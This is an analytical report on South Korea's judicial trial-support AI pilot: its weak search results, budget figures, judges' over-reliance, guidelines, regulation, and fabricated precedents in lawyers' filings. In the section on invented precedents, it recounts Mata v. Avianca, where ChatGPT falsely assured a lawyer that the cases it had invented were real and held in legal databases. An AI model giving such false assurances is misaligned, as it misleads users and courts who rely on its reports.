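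A proper survey would be feasible, since The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026) reported a survey of judges on a different problem earlier the same month. It could ask how many judges have tried the trial-support AI and what they used it for. The system's logs would be even better evidence. If 500 judges tried it in March and 400 were still using it in October, it would probably be saving them time, because nobody seems to be making them use it. If only 30 were still using it in October, the headline would be about right.

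The closest thing to a favourable account comes from KT, which was advertising its own product. Financial News reported that on 2 March 2026 the company announced it would present pilot results from the court project at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair. The Supreme Court had announced the pilot only 17 days earlier, which is too short a time to learn whether a research tool makes trials faster.

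Court staff have a different concern, which is the future of their jobs. In September the courts' research institute and the Korean association of judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents for the public, organised a conference on the subject. The pilot and electronic litigation were part of the background. Edaily summarised one proposal as redeploying staff instead of cutting their numbers. A legal search tool is unlikely to replace many officials by itself, but later functions such as transcription and finding addresses are closer to the work they do.

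### Why the results might be poor

Suppose a judge asks whether a tenant can deduct the cost of repairing a boiler from the rent. The system returns three genuine judgments that don't answer the question: one about unpaid rent, one about the return of a deposit and one about a boiler explosion.

A search by meaning can easily produce such a list because, unless the developers set a minimum score, it returns the closest passages even when none is close enough to help. The judge sees the same kind of list whether the search missed the right judgment or the collection never contained it.

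The table compares the likely causes with the comments in Edaily.

| Possible cause | What a judge would notice | Fit with the comments |
|---|---|---|
| The search ranks the wrong passages first | Genuine but irrelevant precedents | Good |
| The collection lacks the right ruling | Genuine but irrelevant precedents | Good |
| The language model misreads the passages | Relevant precedents with a wrong summary | Poor |
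| The collection is out of date | Relevant precedents that no longer state the law | Poor |
| Judges expect it to match a commercial chatbot | Usable answers that seem weak by comparison | Partial |

The complaint about irrelevant precedents suggests a problem with the search or the collection. The language model could also be the cause, because it may have reworded the question before the search. If it turned the boiler question into a query about unpaid rent, even a perfect search would return the wrong cases.

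The lack of complaints about outdated law is only weak evidence that the collection is current, because a judge who trusts an outdated precedent wouldn't know to complain.

Judges' expectations probably explain part of why the system compares poorly with generative AI. Commercial chatbots answer almost anything directly and fluently, so a court tool that shows three precedents and a cautious summary will seem less capable even when it is more accurate. But the commercial models may actually be better, as the scores on *TriBench-Ko* suggest. Expectations are a poor explanation for the complaint about irrelevant precedents, which judges can recognise whatever other software they use.

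The NCA could separate most of these causes by following up individual failures, and it would learn more from a few dozen of them than from another hundred general complaints. When a judge finds the right ruling by hand after the system has missed it, staff could check whether the ruling is in the collection. If it is, they could use the search log to see what query the system used and how high the ruling ranked. If the ruling came 40th and the system passed on only the top 20, the developers would know to work on the ranking.

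### The fixes an expert proposed

Alongside the article, Edaily published an interview on what would make AI for the courts trustworthy. According to Edaily, the most important things are real-time information on statutes and precedents and stronger automatic checking.

Live updates would help with questions where the law has recently changed, but not with the boiler question if the controlling ruling is twenty years old and already in the collection.

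The value of automatic checking depends on what the software checks. Software that only checks that each case exists and each quotation is exact would not filter out the boiler explosion judgment, because that judgment is genuine.

To catch that error, the software has to check relevance, which the controls ZDNet Korea described in September would do. It could reject any precedent that doesn't deal with a tenant's right to deduct repair costs. If judges complain mainly about irrelevant precedents, those controls should come before live updates.

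A strict relevance check, however, will sometimes reject a useful precedent with unusual facts, and the judge will never see it. That could affect the ruling, whereas an irrelevant result only wastes a minute or two of the judge's time. The system could reduce this risk by moving doubtful precedents to a separate list instead of hiding them.

### What the spending figures mean

Through September 2026, the courts had spent none of the 10.8 billion won budgeted that year for their two AI projects. They did spend money on the trial-support AI in 2026, but it came from the 2025 budget. Kim Dong-a, the legislator who also raised the missing privacy assessment, released figures on the two projects in October 2026. 최 reported them under a headline saying that the courts had spent nothing, which is correct only for the 2026 budgets.

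| Period | Spent on the trial-support AI | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 577 million won | 2025 budget of 4,706 million won |
| First half of 2026 | 3,895 million won | 2025 budget, carried over |
| January to September 2026 | 0 | 2026 budget of 4,239 million won |

South Korean agencies can generally carry money into the next year if they have signed a contract but not yet paid the contractor. The NCA signed with KT in July 2025, more than halfway through the budget year, so a low figure for 2025 is unsurprising. Public bodies also tend to pay much of a contract's price after inspecting the work. The pilot opened in February 2026, and most of the first year's money went out in the first half of 2026, which fits this pattern.

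The NCA signed the second year's contract in April 2026. In the first year, most of the payments came about six to eleven months after signing. The same delay would put the second year's main payments between October 2026 and March 2027, after the period that Kim's figures cover. The contractors could therefore be working normally even though nothing from the 2026 budget had been spent by September.

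The courts paid 577 million won within about five months of signing the first contract, but nothing over the same period after signing the second. This may be because KT asked for an advance only in the first year, or because the second year's work started slowly.

Payments have been roughly in line with the time elapsed, but they lag behind the annual budgets because the NCA has been requesting money well before it needs to pay it out. By the end of September 2026, the courts had paid 4.472 billion won, or about 31% of the 14.5 billion won contract, assuming it all went to the contractors. About 14 of the planned 45 months had passed, or 32%. 凤凰网's *AI幻觉让法官头疼，韩国计划向滥用AI的律师开罚单* (2026), a Chinese report based on Korean press coverage, gives the project's total funding as 16.1 billion won, which would lower the share spent to 28%.

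The 2025 figures also leave 234 million won, about 5% of the budget, unexplained. 최 described the 3,895 million won as the remainder of that year's budget, but subtracting the 577 million leaves 4,129 million. The difference may be a saving from a contract that cost less than planned.

Kim called it a typical waste of public money to leave budgets unspent and then ask for billions of won more. "Waste" is too strong for the trial-support AI, because the courts used nearly all of the 2025 money in the end. But the criticism of the budgeting is fair, because money that sits unused for most of a year could have paid for something else, and the courts have asked for another 6,796 million won for the two projects in 2027. The NCA could answer Kim by publishing a payment schedule that shows when each part of the work is due.

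### The sentencing project has not started

The other 6,578 million won in Kim's figures, about 61% of the headline total, was the first budget for the Sentencing Commission's separate AI project. For this project, the lack of spending does show that development had not begun, because no company had a contract to build it.

This money is also harder to carry over without a signed contract, so the commission could lose it at the end of the year unless it got permission in advance. The NCA has already lost a budget in a similar way because of the late order for security equipment that 정 reported.

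Delaying the sentencing system may do less harm than delaying the trial-support project. The judges' search tool already exists and needs improving, while the courts still have to decide what a sentencing system should be allowed to do. The commission could use the time for the preparatory work Oh recommends.

### What the NCA told parliament

When Kim promised to question the NCA at the parliamentary audit, the judiciary committee had already held its main session with the Supreme Court on 6 October. Kim still had a chance to do so at the committee's final session on 26 October.

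Press coverage of that session was about politics. 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 법원행정처장, "오세훈 무죄 조희대 책임론은 적절치 않아"*, reported that members of Kim's party pressed NCA head Noh Kyung-pil about the Seoul mayor's acquittal on appeal and the Chief Justice's responsibility for recent rulings. Noh replied that neither the Chief Justice nor the NCA interferes in lower-court trials. The article contains no exchange about AI, but Kim may have asked about it in the session or in writing. The Assembly's minutes are the best place to check.

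### The second phase

In late 2026, judges still did not have the functions that read case files. The Korea Times reported in February that development could start "as early as this year", but the October timetable in Financial News scheduled issue analysis and the review of new cases for 2027 and 2028.

The February wording expressed only a hope, so the courts have not clearly missed a deadline. The second-year contract shows that the project has moved past its first year, but not that anyone has started writing the new functions. The contractors may be preparing the litigation records first, since the software must be able to read case files before anyone can test it properly on them.

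The system could summarise a complaint and the defendant's response well even if its search kept returning irrelevant precedents, because this part of the second phase needs only the documents in that case. Judges also have fewer alternatives for this work because the files are confidential. The planned "law clerk" reports do depend on the search, since they combine the case file with legal sources, and a bad search would fill them with irrelevant precedents.

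The schedule leaves little room for further delay. If work on issue analysis lasts until the end of 2028 and the contract ends in April 2029, the contractors will have about four months to develop any functions they have not built in parallel, which may include the checks on draft rulings.

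## Could judges come to rely on it too much, and what rules guard against that?

Few judges seem to rely on the trial-support AI so far, partly because its results are often poor. The risk of over-reliance would grow if the system improved. Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University, told The Korea Times that judges may check the output at first but could come to depend on the AI's conclusions over time "without adequate cross-checking". He thinks this could erode their judgment.

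Even a conscientious judge can come to rely on the system too much. Suppose a judge spends five minutes checking each of 50 answers and finds mistakes in two of them. That is more than two hours of checking per mistake, and a judge with a full caseload will probably start checking less. Judges could then accept more wrong answers from a more accurate system. If 20% of answers are wrong and judges catch 90% of the mistakes, they accept wrong answers 2% of the time. If only 5% are wrong but judges catch 40% of the mistakes, they accept wrong answers 3% of the time.

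### Routine cases

Lee Ho-sun also told the newspaper that AI could reduce judges' workload by delivering conclusions in summary cases, meaning routine ones that a court can assess more or less mechanically. This would free more judges for full trials. The two views are compatible if courts can easily separate routine cases from difficult ones, and he called for clear guidelines on the scope of AI use.

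But routine cases can contain many errors that nobody contests. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment, meaning a judgment against someone who did not respond to the lawsuit. In 37 cases, the creditor should have corrected the paperwork first. In four, the court should have reduced the amount. In another four, major defects, such as an expired time limit for suing, should have prevented the judgment. Defendants respond to fewer than 9% of debt collection lawsuits in California, so there is rarely an opponent to point out mistakes.

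These errors got past human reviewers, who have only a few minutes per case, so AI might well do better. But if the AI reached the conclusion and a judge merely signed it, its mistakes would be just as hard to notice. It would be safer for the AI to flag possible defects and a person to decide. Other staff would also review a random sample of cases without the AI, to check whether the people deciding had stopped catching its mistakes.

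In South Korea's summary criminal procedure, a judge can impose a fine based on the case documents, without a hearing. The defendant then has seven days to ask for a full trial, but this safeguard helps only defendants who realise that something is wrong.

### Experiments with law students and judges

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for reviewing default judgments. It searches the case file, recommends whether each legal requirement is met, and links its explanation to quotes from the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. The students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took about 26% less time on each requirement.

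The table gives the share of correct decisions for four of the seven requirements.

| What the students checked | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Whether the amount requested matched the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

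If the students had accepted every recommendation, the last two columns would be the same. In the first two rows they did slightly better than the AI, which suggests they corrected some of its mistakes. But the difference of two percentage points is only about four decisions out of 217, so it could be luck.

Students using the AI may also have relied on it too much. In 24 of the evaluations, the evidence for the debtor's address was defective. Students working alone caught about 18 of these defects, while students with the AI caught about 16. Those with the AI may have stopped looking when it raised no objection, but the difference could also be due to chance.

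The study session lasted four hours, so it can't show whether people check the assistant's answers less after months of use. Worledge and colleagues warn that long-term use could lead people to rely on the assistant too much or too little, and plan a year-long study at the court.

A much larger experiment in Pakistan tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in footnotes. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

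Districts with more trained users resolved more cases. Where 20% of the judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. If the whole gain came from those judges, each would have closed about 32% more cases. That seems too large an effect for how little they used the tool. They sent a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, while the average judge in the study decides 115 cases a month, so they sent about one prompt for every five cases. The researchers randomised judges, not districts, so something else may have helped the districts with more trained users.

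The quality measures were reassuring but indirect. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but the records end in 2024, and the researchers can't yet tell how many rulings higher courts reversed. A language model also compared opinions that judges wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific training, and 42% of the time for judges without the chatbot. The model agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other. But a well-written opinion can still rest on a chatbot's answer that the judge never checked.

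*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training lowered the proportion of requests that inappropriately asked the chatbot to do part of the judging. The number of such requests may still have risen, because judges with the specific training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took the general course. The proportion would have had to fall by nearly 90% for the number to stay the same.

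Training also moved judges towards using AI to improve and summarise text and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where answers take more work to verify. South Korea's pilot mainly answers legal questions, but planned functions such as summaries of case files are closer to the uses that the training encouraged.

The best evidence about change over time comes from a different kind of AI, and it weighs against Lee Ho-sun's prediction. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies, mostly from the United States, of risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In one study, the scores influenced judges less over time. In a randomised trial with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but the recommendations did not significantly change how often judges were wrong about who would reoffend. The review found no sign of over-reliance.

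However, judges can resist a risk score more easily than a legal answer, because they have read about the defendant and usually have an opinion already. A judge who asks whether alien registration protects a tenant may have no opinion yet, and the system supplies both an answer and an argument for it.

### Whether showing the sources is enough

The Supreme Court says the safeguards against over-reliance are that the system shows its sources and the judge makes the decision. Worledge and colleagues' results support showing sources, since checking a highlighted quote is quicker than finding it. They also cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, so links to evidence are probably better than an account of how the system reached its answer.

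But the students had the whole case file, about 55 pages on average, and could look through it for anything the AI had missed. A judge can't look through millions of judgments that way, and checking the sources shown on the screen won't reveal a precedent that the AI left out.

Telling judges to verify answers has a limited effect too. In a Boston University experiment reported by Scientific American, warning people about AI summaries of sources led them to check more often. The warning made no significant difference on maths problems, partly because some participants already trusted AI with maths. Some also said the time limit made them check less, and judges work under time pressure every day.

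Judges have already failed to catch errors in some cases. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after litigants found invented quotes and misstated case outcomes. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Having a judge make the final decision did not prevent these mistakes.

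The NCA could test Lee Ho-sun's prediction by recording how often users open a source. If they opened one for 80% of answers in their first month and 30% in their sixth, he would probably be right. Some of the drop might be because judges already knew the precedents, so the NCA could also put deliberate mistakes in a few answers during training exercises and see how many judges notice. It should not put mistakes in answers that judges might use in real cases.

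### Who decides what judges see first

A judge might hesitate to research an argument for an unpopular ruling if court administrators could see records of the search, because the NCA also handles personnel matters. The NCA does not appear to have said who can see judges' searches. It could count how often users open sources without storing their names.

Article 103 of the Constitution guarantees judges' independence, which has to include freedom from pressure within the judiciary. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI can help, not replace, judges to better handle trials* that two senior judges said AI should help judges exercise their conscience, not replace it.

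The NCA can influence rulings without telling judges how to rule, because it controls which documents the system searches and, with its contractors, how the software ranks them. Suppose the Supreme Court has not settled a question, and 60 district court judgments favour tenants while 40 favour landlords. The system shows the five closest matches, which all happen to favour tenants. Many judges may now see the same five, whereas judges who typed different words into the old keyword database would often have found different judgments. If judges follow those five, their own rulings enter the collection and make the tenants' side look even stronger.

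Consistency is often good, since people with the same dispute should get the same result. Once the Supreme Court has settled a question, every judge should see its ruling first. The danger is mainly in unsettled questions, where disagreement among lower courts helps the Supreme Court see the arguments. The NCA also ran the old database, but the AI's short list with a summary probably influences judges more than a long list of search results.

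China has gone further towards uniformity. Its Same Type Case Reference system finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article on courts in three countries that is unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot. The South Korean pilot only supports research, and no public account describes a duty for judges to follow its results or explain why they depart from them. Winter (2022), writing about AI that makes judicial decisions, argued that solutions to discrimination and lack of transparency were available or on the way, but that it was still unclear how to protect judicial independence.

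According to MLex's *Committee formed to oversee wider use of AI by judges* (2025), the Judicial AI Committee's eight members advise the NCA's minister. The committee therefore offers limited protection, because the minister is also responsible for the system. A panel of trial judges from outside the NCA could review changes to the collection and the ranking. On unsettled questions, the system could show judgments from each side and how many it found for each, so that a judge in the example would know about the 40 rulings for landlords.

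### The 2025 guidelines and the 2026 guidebook

In February 2025, a study group of judges produced guidelines on AI in the judiciary. They cover the basics of the technology, principles for developing and adopting it, and cautions for judges who use AI or hear cases that involve it. According to MLex's *Guidelines on using AI in courts adopted in South Korea* (2025), their general position is that AI can make courts more efficient and improve access to justice, but is only one way to serve the judiciary's core values.

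Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary gives more specific advice. It says judges should avoid putting sensitive or confidential data into public AI tools and should assess the output critically. People who use AI to produce submissions or evidence, including images, video and audio, should disclose it. Neither account mentions a duty for judges to disclose their own use, or a penalty for ignoring the guidelines. A study group wrote the guidelines, so they are probably not binding.

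A year later, the NCA published its guidebook for judges who use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A team of eight judges and a secretary had worked on it since October 2025 under Kwon Changhwan, a presiding judge who also sits on the Judicial AI Committee. According to The Asia Business Daily, the checklist covers keeping the final decision with the judge. Judges must also ask themselves whether they have assumed the output may contain errors and verified it separately, and whether they have clearly defined the purpose of using AI and the scope of any personal data processing.

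The guidebook also teaches judges to write prompts that give the AI a role, task, goal, background and format, then to follow up on its first response and verify the result themselves. One technique is to have the AI argue both sides of a case, with each side rebutting the other. This could make a judge less likely to accept the first answer, although both arguments might omit the same precedent.

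The guidebook includes 20 examples, with ratings of how difficult the prompts are to write. The ratings do not measure how much harm an error could do. The last column of this table, which is not from the guidebook, illustrates this.

| Example | Prompt difficulty | Possible harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Make the gist of a judgment easier to read | Low | The new wording changes the meaning |
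| Check a medical expert's figure for lost earning capacity | Low | The injured person gets the wrong damages |
| Calculate detention periods in a spreadsheet | Intermediate | Someone stays in custody too long |
| Map the statutes that apply in an administrative case | Intermediate | The map leaves out the controlling provision |
| Review whether an international convention applies | High | The court applies the wrong law |

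Singapore's courts sort uses of AI by risk. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory, they rate summarising as low-risk and AI-assisted drafting as medium-risk, and they avoid using AI to predict outcomes or automate decisions. A similar rating would help South Korean judges see that the answer to an easy prompt can still need careful checking.

The medical expert example also raises a privacy problem, because an expert opinion contains health information about one of the parties. A judge who followed the 2025 guidelines would have to keep those details out of ChatGPT and perhaps submit only the formula and the numbers.

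The guidebook covers commercial tools, so the main guidance for judges who use the trial-support AI is the Supreme Court's warning from the launch. Much of the guidebook's checklist also applies to the courts' own system, and the NCA could adapt that checklist before the second phase, when the AI will start to read case files.

### Whether the AI Basic Act applies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not clearly cover judges' use of AI. It places extra duties on businesses that develop or provide "high-impact" AI. The list of high-impact uses does not mention trials, but it does include assessments that greatly affect a person's rights, such as those for hiring and loans, and decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a public service.

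A system that recommends sentences might fit one of these categories. Legal search fits less easily because it answers a question about the law and does not assess a person. Even if the Act applied, its duties would probably fall on KT, or possibly the NCA, and not on judges, who would be users. The science ministry administers the Act, so strict enforcement would also raise a constitutional problem by giving part of the executive a say over the tools judges use.

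The European Union's AI Act is more explicit. It lists AI meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, which seems to cover a tool like South Korea's. From December 2027, high-risk systems will need an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights, according to the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. CEPEJ also found that countries had no systematic way to collect data on the effects of AI in their courts, so South Korea is not unusual in having published so little about results.

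Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazil's rules for AI in courts prohibit some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others. South Korea's judiciary includes recidivism assessment in its roadmap, so it will need to decide which personal characteristics such a system may use.

### Who answers for an error

Judges are responsible for their rulings, whatever tools they use. Seo Yoon Lee, a judge at the Supreme Court's training institute, said at a seminar that "every judgment comes with a judge's name on it" and that a machine cannot take responsibility.

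In a three-judge panel, judges who never saw the AI's answer may be responsible for it. An associate judge might use the system to research a draft, which the other two would then read without knowing which parts came from the AI. The associate could note which authorities came only from the AI, so the others know to check them.

The organisations behind the system should be held responsible as well as the judge, because an individual judge can't fix a search that repeatedly misses Supreme Court rulings. The NCA has to make the contractors fix such a fault, warn users, and identify judges who may have relied on bad answers in pending cases.

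At the same seminar, Seo Yoon Lee described a model that South Korean courts had proposed, which requires the knowledge and consent of all parties before AI is used. Melnitsky (2026) reported this in *AI Creates Challenges for Judges and Courts Around the World* ten days before the pilot's launch. No account of the pilot mentions asking parties for consent, so a party would probably not learn that a judge had used the AI.

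Requiring consent for every legal search would be excessive. Judges don't ask the parties before using a database or consulting a law clerk, and a party could withhold consent just to cause delay. Telling the parties when AI summarises their evidence or drafts part of a ruling is easier to justify, because an error could misrepresent what they told the court.

A party can appeal a wrong ruling without knowing whether AI contributed to it. If the judge missed a controlling precedent, the appeal can cite it. But an appeal takes months and costs money. If the AI finds a decisive judgment that neither side has cited, the judge could tell both sides and invite them to comment before ruling.

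Heo Seongwook, a law professor at Seoul National University, has proposed much stronger safeguards for AI-based decisions by government agencies. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithms with Opaque Decision Processes*, which covers his report, he wants affected people to be able to demand accurate input data and object to the result. He also argues that courts should examine a decision more closely when the algorithm behind it is opaque. The proposals do not cover judges' own use of AI, but judges who hold agencies to such standards will find it harder to defend not disclosing that use.

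### Independence and reasons as design requirements

Sungsoo Choi and Oh want legal requirements built into the system's design from the start, whereas rules and warnings take effect after it is built. These requirements include reason-giving, culpability and judicial independence. They discuss software that predicts judgments and sentences, so their argument applies only partly to legal search.

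Culpability matters a great deal for a sentencing model but little in a search for the law on alien registration. Suppose a model predicts a longer sentence for a burglar because people with unstable jobs received longer sentences in the past. The prediction might be accurate, but an unstable job does not make the burglary worse.

The duty to give reasons also affects the two kinds of system differently. A judge can read a precedent that the search found and explain in the ruling why it applies, but a predicted sentence of 18 months comes with no legal reason. The simpler models that Choi and Oh recommend would at least show how the burglar's employment affected the prediction. But a judge who knew that a previous conviction had added four months to the prediction would still have to justify those four months.

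Judicial independence matters at least as much for legal search as for a sentencing model, because judges could use search in every kind of case, but a sentencing model only after a conviction. Concern for independence should affect decisions the NCA is making now, such as who can see judges' questions and how the system presents conflicting judgments. These decisions are much easier to change during a pilot than after thousands of judges depend on the system.

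## Can it help judges catch invented precedents in court filings?

The trial-support AI could help judges check the precedents that lawyers and litigants cite, but there is no public evidence that judges use it for this. The simplest part of the job, finding out whether a cited case exists, doesn't need a language model. The courts have offered a public lookup for case numbers since February 2026, the month the pilot opened.

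### What judges find in filings

At the Daegu High Court, a lawyer cited a Supreme Court precedent that did not exist. When the court asked for clarification, the lawyer cited another nonexistent case. Lee described this incident in June 2026, along with two others in which the source was real but did not fit the argument. A lawyer in Gwangju cited Article 451 of the Civil Procedure Act for something unrelated to it. At the Ulsan District Court, a lawyer cited an unrelated Supreme Court precedent and later admitted looking it up with Google's Gemini without properly reviewing the content.

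In April 2026, Seoul High Court judges wrote in a footnote that three case numbers in a defendant's appeal brief did not seem to exist, according to Financial News. The case was a dispute over the return of a deposit.

Invented precedents are hard to spot by eye because they look right. In *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a lawyer's column on unverified AI output, 정 (2026) points out that they have realistic case numbers and the usual wording of a holding. A South Korean case number consists of a year, a syllable or two for the type of case, and a serial number, so a language model that has seen thousands of them can easily produce a new one in the same format.

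### What checking costs a judge

A judge in Seoul told Lee that footnotes used to be enough to point out non-existent cases. There are now so many that the judge puts them in brackets in the main text and has to check every cited case. Another judge said checking takes too long because the lawyer may simply have made a typing error.

An invented case takes longer to check than a real one. If a search for the case number finds nothing, a careful judge may try a similar number or another year, search by subject, and finally write to the lawyer. Suppose a brief cites 12 precedents and each takes two minutes to look up. If two can't be found and the judge spends another 20 minutes on each, the total is 64 minutes, not counting the time needed to read the ten real ones.

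### The October 2026 survey

The Supreme Court surveyed judges who handle civil, family and administrative cases from 6 to 16 October 2026. Edaily reported that the courts wanted to know the extent of the problem before preparing countermeasures. The Korea Herald published these results in November:

| What judges had seen in filings | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent precedents | 196 | 80.7% |
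| False precedents | 159 | 65.4% |
| False or non-existent laws and regulations | 41 | 16.9% |
| False or non-existent academic works | 10 | 4.1% |

The newspaper doesn't explain how a "false" precedent differs from a non-existent one. "False" probably means that the case is real but the filing misdescribes it, as in Ulsan.

According to the newspaper, the survey covered 360 judges, but the percentages are based on a smaller number. If 196 judges are 80.7%, the total is 196 / 0.807, or about 243, and the other three rows give the same total. Most likely, the court asked 360 judges and 243 answered, about 8% of the country's judges. 김 (2026), in *판사 81% "AI가 만든 '가짜 판례' 경험"*, also treats the 81% as a share of the judges surveyed. It is also possible that all 360 answered and the 243 are only those who had seen some kind of false citation. In that case, the 196 would still be 54% of the 360.

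The survey counted judges, not filings, so a judge who saw one invented case in a year counts the same as one who saw them every week. Judges who had wasted time on false citations may also have been more willing to answer.

The English report almost certainly contains a mistranslation where it says that 164 judges "themselves have cited false precedents". The Korean report, 이데일리's *판사 10명 중 8명 "AI가 지어낸 가짜 판례 받아봤다"* (2026), says that the false citations came from the parties themselves as well as from lawyers. The translator seems to have attached "themselves" to the judges. The 164 are therefore judges who had seen false citations from litigants, while 136 had seen them from lawyers. The newspaper gives the 136 as 57.6%, which implies that 236 judges answered this question. The 164 would then be about 69%, and at least 64 judges must have seen both.

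The survey is the best available measure because the NCA keeps no count of its own. Democratic Party legislator Kim Han-kyu asked the NCA how many cases had involved invented precedents or fabricated evidence, how often courts had asked the bar association to discipline someone, and what other measures courts had taken. Financial News reported on 25 October that the NCA replied that it collects none of these figures. Individual courts may well have imposed sanctions that the NCA did not compile.

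### Existence, content and current law

Checking a citation means confirming that the case exists, that the filing describes it accurately, and that it is still good law. A citation can pass the first two checks and still mislead. In the alien registration dispute, for example, a mortgage lender's lawyer could accurately quote the appellate judgment whose reasoning the Supreme Court rejected.

| Question | Public case-number checker | Guidebook's prompts for commercial AI | Trial-support AI |
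|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes, for the number alone | Attempted, but unreliable without a database | Possible for cases in its collection |
| Does it say what the filing claims? | No | Possible if the AI has the judgment's text | Possible, and the judge can open the judgment |
| Is it still good law? | No | Possible only with up-to-date sources | Possible if the system records later reversals |

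The checker is on the courts' Judicial Information Disclosure Portal. Anyone can enter a case number, and the checker displays a message if the number does not exist. It would have exposed the citations in Daegu and at the Seoul High Court, but not the one in Ulsan, because that precedent was real.

The checker can also miss an invented case. Courts number their cases in sequence, so a made-up number with a plausible year will often belong to a real case. A lawyer might cite a ruling on loan guarantees under a number that belongs to a boundary dispute. The checker would find the number, and the judge would discover the problem only by reading the judgment. South Korean citations normally include the date of the decision, and checking it along with the number would catch most such coincidences, but the reports on the checker mention only the number.

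One of the 20 examples in the guidebook for judges is checking whether precedents in the parties' briefs are fabricated. The Asia Business Daily reports that the guidebook rates this prompt as intermediate in difficulty. The guidebook also suggests telling the AI to search a specific precedent database. The American case Mata v. Avianca shows why this matters. A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the precedents it had supplied were real, and it answered that they were and that two legal databases had them. Six of them did not exist, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. 정 concludes that asking an AI again does not count as verification.

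That is true of a chatbot answering from memory. But when a current model opens the official database and shows the judgment, a judge can verify the result at once. Many lower-court judgments can be read only for a fee, though, so a model's failure to find one is weak evidence that it was invented.

### What the trial-support AI could add

The courts' own system is in a better position than a public chatbot to check what a case says, because it can draw on judgments inside the court network. The judge could enter the citation and the lawyer's claim about it, and the system would fetch the judgment and compare it with the claim. This is easier than general legal research because the system has to find one named document rather than every relevant precedent, so its weakness at noticing omissions matters less. Mi:dm 2.0 was also fairly good at recognising invented content in *TriBench-Ko*, where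 it had a text to compare with the statement.

The software should check the case number with an exact lookup, not a search by meaning. An embedding model represents numbers that differ by one digit almost identically, so a system that searches only by similarity might return the nearest real case for an invented number, and a hurried judge could take that as confirmation. The lookup should also use the courts' full register of cases. If it used only the pilot's collection, a genuine but unpublished ruling would appear not to exist.

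Search by meaning would be more useful for separating typing errors from inventions. Suppose a brief cites a non-existent case for the rule that a tenant loses protection by moving their registration elsewhere. The judge searches for the rule and finds a real Supreme Court judgment that states it, whose case number matches the cited one except that two digits are swapped. The lawyer probably made a typing error. If the search finds nothing similar, the citation is more suspicious, but this isn't proof of invention, given the complaints about irrelevant results.

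The system could warn a judge that a cited precedent is no longer good law only if staff recorded reversals in the NCA's map of legal relations.

The pilot doesn't read case files, so a judge would have to enter each citation by hand. The second phase could extract them from a brief automatically.

No public account describes a judge using the system to check a party's citations. Choi gave no such example when the pilot opened. Lee mentioned both the pilot and the invented cases in one article but didn't say that the pilot had caught any. In its footnote, as Financial News described it, the Seoul High Court didn't explain how the judges discovered that the numbers were missing. Some judges may be checking citations with the system anyway.

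### Penalties and new duties

An NCA task force began work on false AI-generated claims and evidence in November 2025 and presented its proposals in March 2026. *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs* (Lee, 2026) lists cost orders, disciplinary requests, fines, and duties to disclose the use of AI and verify its output. Courts can already use some of these measures, but others need new law.

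| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying all or part of the litigation costs | Parties and their representatives | Available if the false citation causes delay or expense |
| Restricting arguments based on the filing | Parties and lawyers | Available |
| Naming the false citation in the judgment | Parties and lawyers | Available, and judges do it |
| Request for discipline by the bar association | Lawyers | Available |
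| Fines | Lawyers, and possibly parties | Proposed; needs an amendment to a statute |
| Duty to disclose the use of AI | Parties and lawyers | Proposed; needs a change to the court rules |
| Duty to verify AI-generated content | Parties and lawyers | Proposed; needs a change to the court rules |

The proposed measures appear to have made little progress. In the October survey, nearly 92% of judges said institutional measures were necessary, and The Korea Herald still listed a legal basis for fines and a duty to verify among the measures to be established. Fines depend on the National Assembly, but the Supreme Court makes its own procedural rules, so it could adopt the duties to disclose and verify without legislation.

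The Ministry of Justice is no further along with its guidelines for legal AI services. Its committee met five times between February and July, but the ministry told Kim's office that it had not decided what the guidelines would contain or whether to publish them, according to Financial News.

Courts have no common standard even for the measures they can already use. The NCA posted the task force's proposals on an internal notice board at the end of March but issued no guidelines on applying them. It said uniform guidelines would be inappropriate because judges must consider the facts of each case, how the party behaved and what effect the false material had on the trial.

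The risk of punishing honest typing errors supports the NCA's position on penalties. An automatic fine for every non-existent case number would treat a lawyer who swapped two digits like the one in Daegu. But the NCA could still recommend a common first step, asking whoever filed the brief for a copy of the judgment. A lawyer who made a typing error can send it the same day. The Daegu lawyer had a similar chance and responded with another invented case, which is much better evidence of carelessness than the original citation. A costs order could then reflect the time the other side and the court had lost.

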